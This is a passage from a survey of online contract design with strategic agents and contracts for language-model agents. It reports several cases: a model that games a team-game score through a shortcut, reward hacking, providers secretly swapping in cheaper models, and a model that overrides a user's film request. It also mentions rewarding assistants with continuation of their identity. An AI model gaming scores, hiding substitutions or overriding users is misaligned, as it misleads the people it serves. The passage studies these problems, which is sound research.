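Haghtalab and colleagues also study general games with finitely many actions, where the leader's strategy assigns a probability to each of its m + 1 actions. Each follower action is the best response to the strategies in some region. The leader first samples strategies at random until one lies well inside the most valuable region. It then searches that region for the strategy with the highest payoff, using the follower's responses to tell whether it is still inside. The final strategy is slightly inside the region's border, and the leader abandons it if the follower responds with a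 different action.

The regret is of order H(√m/V + Hm³), up to logarithmic factors, where V is the volume of a ball that fits comfortably inside the region. The regret hardly grows with T, but the other factors can make it very large. With three leader actions (m = 2), a ball of radius 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 1,250. With γ = 0.99 it gives about 85,000, or 0.085 per round over a million rounds. With six actions and a ball of radius 0.05, √m/V alone is more than a million.

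The bound does not carry over directly to contracts. The leader in this model sees the follower's action, but a principal facing hidden actions sees only an outcome, so it cannot tell from one round which region it is in.

### When the principal does not know γ

To choose D, the principal needs to know how patient the agent is. For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues avoid needing to know this by running several searches with different delays. The first search uses every second round, the second every fourth, the third every eighth, and so on. A million rounds allow 20 searches. If the agent has γ = 0.99 and the principal tolerates an ε of 0.01, the tenth search, with a delay of 1,024, is the first the agent cannot mislead.

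The principal does not know which search is the first reliable one. Each search keeps a range of possible answers, and the ranges of all searches that are slow enough contain the truth, so they overlap. Starting from the slowest search, the principal looks for the longest run of searches whose ranges all overlap and picks an answer from the overlap. That run always includes the first reliable search, so the answer is at least as accurate as that search's range.

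When the buyer's value is fixed, not knowing γ multiplies the loss from delay by about log T. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether this extra factor is avoidable.

### Linear contracts

*New Perspectives in Online Contract Design* (Zuo, 2024) applied the pricing method to linear contracts. The agent chooses an effort level from a continuous range, and average output equals effort. If the agent receives a share β of the output, it increases its effort until the marginal cost of effort equals β. The principal keeps the remaining 1 − β, so its expected profit is 1 − β times the effort. This has the same form as a seller's revenue, with 1 − β as the price and effort as the demand.

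Effort changes smoothly with the share, so the payoff has no jumps, but an agent loses very little by distorting its effort. If effort a costs the agent a²/2, its best effort at share β is β, and deviating by d lowers its payoff by only d²/2. An agent that could gain 0.01 from deception may therefore be willing to change its effort by up to 0.14. At a share of one half, that changes the principal's payoff by 0.07, compared with a best possible payoff of 0.25. To hold the change in effort to 0.01, the principal has to limit the gain from deception to 0.00005, which raises the delay from 66 to 116 rounds when γ = 0.9.

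Zuo's regret bound is of order

√(T log T) + log(T/(λ(1 − γ))) · log(T/log T) / log(1/γ),

where λ is a lower bound on how quickly the marginal cost of effort rises. The first term is the cost of learning and the second is the cost of delay. The next table gives both for a million rounds with λ = 1, omitting constants.

| γ | Loss per round from learning | Loss per round from delay |
|---|---|---|
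| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.232 |

At γ = 0.999, the bound is almost as large as the 0.25 the principal could earn in the example, so it guarantees almost nothing. The result also requires a unique best share, with the payoff curving down around it.

Zuo sketches an extension to contracts that may pay any amount for each outcome, as long as a better outcome never pays less. The principal first posts a range of linear contracts to learn the agent's costs. If raising the share from 0.5 to 0.6 increases average output by 0.1, the extra effort must cost the agent between 0.05 and 0.06, because the agent was unwilling to make it at the lower share but willing at the higher one. The principal then waits out the delay before it computes and offers the best contract. If agents best-respond exactly and returns to effort diminish, about 1/ε⁶ rounds are enough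 to come within ε of the best contract. Zuo does not give a regret bound for the version with delay.

### Private types and false reports

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which the agent's type changes at random from round to round and only the agent sees it. The principal announces a menu with one option for each type, and each option is a lottery over a finite list of principal actions, which could be contracts. The agent reports a type, truthfully or not, and then takes a hidden action. The principal sees only the report, the outcome and its own reward. It does not know γ or how long the relationship will last.

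The principal does not need to trust the reports, because it treats each one as a choice from the menu. An agent's choice depends only on how its payoffs from the principal's actions compare, which one can picture as a direction. With three actions, every type corresponds to a point on a circle. The principal offers lotteries that lean in different directions, and the agent chooses the one closest to its own direction. The choice shows which part of the circle contains the agent's type, and the principal can halve that part and test again. After each test, it offers the same uninformative menu for a while to create the delay.

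Once the principal has located every type, it offers menus in which each type prefers its own option by a small margin, even if the estimates are slightly wrong. It uses a UCB rule to learn which of these menus is most profitable, and keeps each menu for a whole batch. The expected regret is of order √T · (log T)³.

This rate is much better than the exact rate for unrestricted contracts with many outcomes, but the benchmark is less demanding because the principal competes only with the best menu it could build from a finite list, not with every possible set of payments. The constants in the bound also grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and the bound holds only when T is large enough.

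T may have to be very large before the delay is long enough. Wu and colleagues make the delay grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of menu updates, so it eventually becomes long enough for any γ. With a million rounds, the schedule in *Learning to Lead* sets aside about 531,000 for locating the types and uses a delay of 81. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this delay limits the gain from deception to about 0.002 when γ = 0.9, but when γ = 0.99 the limit is 44, which is too high to protect the principal. The schedule would reach a delay of 917 only after about 10¹⁶ rounds.

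### Unrestricted contracts

*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025), by Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, deals with the large errors near a boundary. It assumes the agent takes whichever δ-approximate best response is worst for the principal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the principal can still earn within 2√δ − δ of its usual optimum by moving the contract a fraction √δ of the way towards its own rewards, the same safe direction as before. With δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.19, but it can be much smaller. In the three-action example, paying 3.21 instead of 3 is enough, and the principal's loss is 0.025 on the same scale.

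The same adjustment simplifies learning. Rounding a contract to a nearby grid point changes the agent's payoffs slightly, which has much the same effect as a slightly larger error in the agent's response. A contract with a safety margin can tolerate both. The principal can therefore use a plain grid of payments and a UCB rule, without knowing its own rewards in advance. With m outcomes, its regret against the best contract for such an agent is of order T^(1 − 1/(2(m+1))). Over a million rounds, this is about 0.1 per round with two outcomes and 0.32 with five. The principal loses up to another 2√δ per round compared with the best contract for an agent that responds exactly.

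Bacchiocchi and colleagues suggest that a response might be inexact because the principal misjudges the agent, or because the agent misreads the contract or is unable to work out its best response. Their main model has no discounting, but their result can be combined with Haghtalab and colleagues' method because delay is one way to guarantee a small δ. To keep 2√δ below 0.01, the principal needs a delay of 123 rounds when γ = 0.9 and 1,513 when γ = 0.99. It also needs a bandit algorithm that can handle rewards chosen by an adversary, since a deceptive agent will not always make the same errors. If the principal runs one copy of the algorithm for each round of delay, the loss of 0.1 with two outcomes grows to about 0.22 when γ = 0.9 and 0.34 when γ = 0.99. Delay can therefore protect a principal that uses unrestricted contracts, but it makes learning them even slower.

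### Patient agents

The required delay grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If a manager discounts the future by 5% a year and receives a new contract every year, holding the gain from deception to 0.01 requires a delay of 149 years, or 86 years with the smaller stakes of the refusal example. Better algorithms cannot remove the need for long delays, because Amin and colleagues' lower bound on strategic regret also grows in proportion to the agent's horizon.

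Delay is more practical when agents discount the future because they may soon leave. But if an agent has a 1% chance of leaving after each round, it stays for 100 rounds on average, and only about one agent in 10,000 is still there after 917 rounds. So in practice, the principal would use each agent's behaviour to set contracts for its successors. This works if the successors come from the same population, which Haghtalab and colleagues' framework allows.

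The agent must also know how the principal learns, as Haghtalab and colleagues, Zuo and *Learning to Lead* all assume. An agent that wrongly expects its pay to change in the next round may accept a large loss to influence that change, and its responses could then be much worse than the algorithm allows for.

Announcing the algorithm solves this problem only if the agent believes the announcement. The principal has the information long before the delay ends and would often profit from using it early. Haghtalab and colleagues describe the delay as if a third party held back the agent's responses, and a real one would make the principal's promise to wait easier to believe.

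### Changing conditions

A principal that learns slowly also reacts slowly to real changes. Suppose the cost of action 3 in the three-action example rises from 2 to 2.1. The principal then loses 0.75 per round until it raises the payment from 3 to 3.3, for a total of about 50 with a delay of 66 rounds and 690 with a delay of 917. With the longer delay, the average loss is about 0.07 per round if changes of this size happen every 10,000 rounds, and about 0.69 if they happen every 1,000. In the second case, the principal would do better to pay 3.3 all the time.

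The principal needs to delay its response only to information that the agent can influence. If the change in cost shows up in a public price index, the principal can adjust its contracts at once without giving the agent any reason to lie.

The regret bounds above do not cover such changes, since they assume that the agent's payoffs are fixed or come from a fixed distribution. Haghtalab and colleagues cite a bandit algorithm for rewards that change arbitrarily. With K options and a delay of D rounds, its regret over T rounds is of order √((K + D)T log K). For 32 prices and a million rounds, a delay of 917 rounds raises the regret from about 0.01 to 0.06 per round. Regret is still measured against the best single price for the whole period, not the best price at each moment. The algorithm also assumes accurate feedback, and Haghtalab and colleagues do not know how to limit the harm from a strategic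 buyer's errors.

They also leave open how to extend the method to multi-step tasks, where an agent's action can immediately change the state and therefore the contract the agent receives. Delaying the principal's learning does not remove that effect.

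## Contracts for language-model agents

Someone who gives a task to an AI agent usually sees the result but not which language model produced it or how much computation it took. Many providers charge by the token, the short unit of text that models read and write. A provider paid this way earns more from a longer answer, and it can cut its costs by using a cheaper model without telling the customer. This is a hidden-action problem, and researchers have begun to test contracts as a remedy. In most of these tests, the agent responds to the current contract terms and has no reason to influence later ones.

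### Choosing a model and a token budget

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that privately chooses both a language model and the number of tokens to spend. The principal sees only the accuracy of the answers and pays the agent a share α of their value. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x, quickly at first and then more slowly:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

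M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k measures how quickly its accuracy rises to that level. The model also uses some tokens at the start that produce nothing. If each token costs c, these add a fixed amount to the agent's costs.

Let τ = c/(Mk), the share at which the agent breaks even on the first useful token. For a given model, the agent spends ln(α/τ)/k useful tokens and reaches accuracy M(1 − τ/α). The principal's payoff is then M(1 − α)(1 − τ/α), which is highest when α = √τ.

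This would settle the contract if the agent always used the same model. But a better model usually costs more per token, so the agent uses it only if the agent's share is large enough. The table applies the formulas to two versions of Llama 3.2, a small open model, at the share where Sreenivas and Larson predict the agent will switch models. The principal values each percentage point of accuracy at 1.

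| | Smaller model (1B) | Larger model (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 50% | 82% |
| Cost per token | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Best share if the agent could use only this model | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Tokens used at a share of 0.367 | 695 | 592 |
| Accuracy at a share of 0.367 | 47% | 70% |
| Principal's payoff at a share of 0.367 | 30.0 | 44.6 |

The principal can earn at most 37.2 from the smaller model, at a share of 0.14. The principal's best contract is therefore at the switching point, where its payoff jumps by almost 15.

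The accuracy figures come from running the models on 2,962 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Sreenivas and Larson chose the token costs themselves, mostly to make sure a switch would occur, so the shares are not estimates for real markets.

They then replaced the calculated best response with a learning agent, which is a bandit algorithm rather than a language model. In each of 2,000 rounds, the agent receives a random share, picks one of two models and one of 21 token budgets, and runs the model on 16 problems.

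| Pair of models | Predicted switching share | Learned switching share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek R1, 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma 4, E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |

In two more pairs, theory predicts that the agent will never switch, and it learned to use the predicted model every time. Results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, were similar. Sreenivas and Larson helped the agent by building the form of the theoretical payoff into its estimates. An agent without this help showed similar trends but took longer to learn.

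Finally, they froze the trained agent and let a principal learn which of 21 shares to offer. After 3,000 episodes on MATH, the principal's preferred share was close to the theoretical optimum. If the shares are evenly spaced, the first one above the predicted switching point is 0.40. At that share, the principal would earn about 43 if the agent used the larger model but only about 29 if it used the smaller one. The trained agent switched at almost exactly 0.40, so a small shift in its switching point could determine which amount the principal earned.

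The agent was frozen, so it could not adapt to the principal or do poor work to get a better share. The experiment therefore tests whether a simple learner can find a good contract for a fixed agent, which is the easiest case in the theory.

### Language models as the deciding agent

Sreenivas and Larson also let three larger language models make the agent's choices for the Llama pair. The prompt gave each one the costs, the goal of maximising profit and the results of its last 20 decisions. Over 200 rounds, all three chose the better model more often as the share rose, and nearly always chose it when the share was above the predicted switching point.

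They switched more gradually than the bandit, and two of the three used the better model more often than was profitable at low shares. A principal facing such an agent could sometimes get good work for less than the theoretical minimum. All three also bought too few tokens, which would lower the principal's payoff. The experiment leaves out the cost of running the deciding model, which could exceed the savings from choosing well.

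### Effort that helps a teammate

An agent may also have to decide whether to put effort into something that mainly benefits another agent, such as checking a colleague's plan. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this with a text game based on Holmström's 1982 theory of teams. Holmström showed that when a team divides its output among its members and nobody can observe individual effort, each member generally works too little.

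Two agents each have a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, but only the other agent can find out which. Each agent can either answer its own question for a reward or pay a fee to look up the unsafe option on its partner's list. An agent that looks it up can then post a warning. At the end, each agent picks an option from its own list, and the team succeeds if both pick their most valuable safe option.

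The table gives results for the four commercial models and the best of 14 open models, before any training on the game.

| Model | Looked up the partner's unsafe option | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51% | 22% |
| Fable 5 | 27% | 0% |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59% | 27% |

Eleven of the 14 open models succeeded in less than 2% of games, while choosing valid moves at random succeeded in about 12%. Some models looked up the information but didn't pass it on, and others often gave answers in an invalid format, so the low success rates were not always due to a failure to cooperate.

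In a more controlled test, Malenfant isolated the effect of pay by scripting the partner's behaviour, so that a lookup always led to team success and answering the local question never did. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the tested agent receives a share α of it. A lookup costs the agent a fee k and the 0.35 it would have earned by answering the local question, so it should look up the information only if α is above 0.35 + k. With a fee of 0.10, the agent needs a share above 45%, although the team gains from the lookup whatever the share.

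Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine fees. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched at close to the predicted shares, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. The next table shows how often the models did the lookup when it would change their own payoff slightly.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
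| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 100% |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 did the lookup more than half the time at every share and fee tested. Fable did it in 98% of the decisions where the lookup would leave it worse off, and Opus did it in 46%. Both correctly answered every question about which action paid more, so they had not misunderstood the terms. Some of their written explanations acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

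Such an agent is cheaper for a principal to employ than the theory predicts, but harder to influence with money. The same model can respond differently in another setting. In the full game, where its partner's behaviour was not scripted, Fable's lookup rate fell from 56% with no fee to 6% with a fee of 0.15.

An agent's built-in priorities can also conflict with the principal's wishes. Phelps, in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, describes a language model that was supposed to pick a film for a user who wanted to watch Nazi propaganda. It chose a romantic comedy and cited its developer's ethical guidelines. Few people would object to that choice, but a contract model that includes only payments and effort would not predict it.

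*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's elasticity, meaning how strongly its behaviour responds to a contract, instead of assuming a best response. It also suggests rewarding a long-lived assistant with the continuation of its identity, a reward that human contracts lack.

There is less evidence on language models as principals. The planner in the LLM Economist is one such principal, and *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025) studies language models that design contracts under moral hazard.

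### Paying for the quality of text

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, study a provider that may secretly use a cheaper model. Their contracts base payment on an automatic score of the text's quality instead of on its length.

Suppose a user wants a provider to write code with an expensive model, which passes an automatic test 80% of the time. A cheaper model passes 40% of the time and saves the provider c per task. If the user pays a bonus B when the code passes, the expensive model is worthwhile for the provider if 0.8B − c ≥ 0.4B, so B must be at least 2.5c. With the smallest such bonus, the user pays 2c on average, twice the extra cost of the expensive model.

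This bonus works like a statistical test of which model wrote the code. The test wrongly accepts the cheaper model 40% of the time and wrongly rejects the expensive one 20% of the time. The smallest bonus that works is

B = c/(1 − 0.4 − 0.2) = 2.5c,

so a test with a lower sum of error rates allows a smaller bonus. If the user instead wants the lowest average payment, the test should minimise the ratio of wrong acceptances to correct ones, which is one half here.

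More evidence can make the contract cheaper, for example if the user pays only when two independent tasks both pass. The expensive model passes both 64% of the time and the cheaper one 16%, so a bonus of 4.17c covers the extra cost of 2c. The average payment falls from 2c to 1.33c per task. Using the cheaper model for only one of the two tasks is also unprofitable, since it lowers the expected bonus by 1.33c and saves only c.

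Saig and colleagues prove that this connection holds much more generally, and they use it to design contracts for users who do not know the provider's costs. These cost-robust contracts work for a range of possible costs. In the example, the user could set the bonus for the largest plausible value of c, and it would still work if c were smaller. If there are several cheaper models, the contract corresponds to a test that must guard against all of them. In experiments on code generation and MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, cost-robust contracts were only slightly more expensive than contracts based on known costs.

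Users have difficulty detecting the substitution directly. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) cites a study of many auditing methods, which concluded that a model's answers alone rarely reveal the substitution. More reliable methods need statistical data from the provider or special hardware.

Quality checks also cost money, and a noisy check can give a low score to a provider that used the expensive model. *Adaptive Contracts* therefore lets the user start with a cheap check and decide from the result whether to pay for a more accurate one. Sreenivas and Larson consider the simpler case of a fixed checking cost in every round. This cost doesn't change the best share to offer, but if it exceeds the principal's payoff, the principal should not hire the agent.

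### Paying for only part of the job

A contract that pays for a quality score can draw effort away from anything the score leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. Suppose an employee will work ten hours for a flat wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between two tasks. The employer can ask for five hours on each. If the employer then adds a bonus of one cent an hour for the first task only, each hour moved to it earns the employee a cent for no extra effort. The employee will therefore spend all ten hours on the first task and none on the second.

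A tiny bonus has such a large effect because the two tasks draw on the same effort, and how tiring the work is depends only on the total. If long hours on a single task were more tiring than the same hours split between both, a small bonus would shift only some of the effort. The employer can avoid the problem by paying both tasks at the same rate. If it can measure only one task but needs both done, a flat wage may be better than any bonus. A coding agent rewarded only for passing tests has the same incentive to neglect security or readable code.

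A related problem appeared when Malenfant had language models improve their own instructions for the team game. In the method, called GEPA, a model is given its past games and scores and proposes better prompts. Muse Spark's team success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but its lookup rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The game was built so that the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. Muse Spark had learned this pattern, so it chose the option with the next highest value.

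The score rewarded correct choices, and the shortcut was an efficient way to make them in this version of the game. But the shortcut's success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to visible value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was unsafe. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89% and 100% of these games, respectively.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains models on sets of games that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on visible values can solve them all. It replays each game with and without the lookup, and rewards the lookup only if it improved the result by more than it cost. After this training, Muse and Opus did every lookup and succeeded in every game under all three patterns. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B looked up the information 99% of the time in the original game but succeeded in only 42% of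 games, because it often failed to pass on or use what it had found.

### Designing the reward for a language model

Developers often steer a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores responses according to what users prefer. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of scores as a Stackelberg game. The leader sets the score for each response, and the language model follows by adjusting how likely it is to give each one. The leader can set scores that differ from the user's true preferences.

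The language model maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It helps keep the text fluent, but it also preserves the original model's biases. The best response has a simple form, in which each response's new probability is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β).

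In one example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these answers at 1 and 2 respectively. If β is 1, rewards equal to these values raise the neutral answer's probability to only 23%, and the user's average utility is 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the probability to 69% and the utility to 1.69.

Very large rewards would push the neutral answer close to 100%, but they also invite reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores for poor or incoherent text. Wang and colleagues therefore limit rewards to between 0 and a cap B, and compare these bounds to the limits on payments in a contract. Unlike a payment, a reward does not reduce the leader's own payoff, so only the cap keeps the leader from setting very large rewards.

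Under these limits, the best reward gives B to each response the user values above a threshold and 0 to each response the user values below it. Raising one response's reward takes probability from all the others, which helps the user only if that response is better than the current average. The threshold therefore equals the user's average utility under the best reward.

An invented example shows how this differs from simply exaggerating the user's preferences. The user values three responses at 0, 1 and 2. The responses' original probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, respectively, β is 1, and the cap is 3.

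| Rewards | Chance of the best response | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (the user's own values) | 34% | 1.06 |
| 0, 1.5, 3 (the same values, stretched) | 51% | 1.36 |
| 0, 3, 3 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 69% | 1.48 |

The last row is optimal. The middle response gets no reward because its value of 1 is below the average of 1.48.

The threshold depends on the prompt, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a small sample of candidate responses or next words. In practice, they replace the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, because a small error near the threshold would otherwise change a reward from 0 to B. The method changes which words the model chooses as it generates text, without retraining it, and works with two existing techniques, ARGS and controlled decoding. The researchers tested it on two 8-billion-parameter models and two datasets of human preferences. The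 table gives average scores from the reward model that represents the user.

| Model, dataset and technique | No steering | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Qwen3, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
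| Llama 3, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Shaping helped in every case, though in all but one its additional gain was smaller than the gain from steering with the original rewards. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding for Llama 3 because it brought no improvement even with the original rewards.

The same reward model guided and graded the responses, so higher scores could partly reflect reward hacking. To check this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts in each setting. GPT-4 rated the shaped version as good as or better than the original-reward version 67% of the time on average, with a range of 59% to 75%. Ties count as successes, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%. The results make it unlikely that the gains come mainly from reward hacking, but they don't show how often users would notice an improvement.
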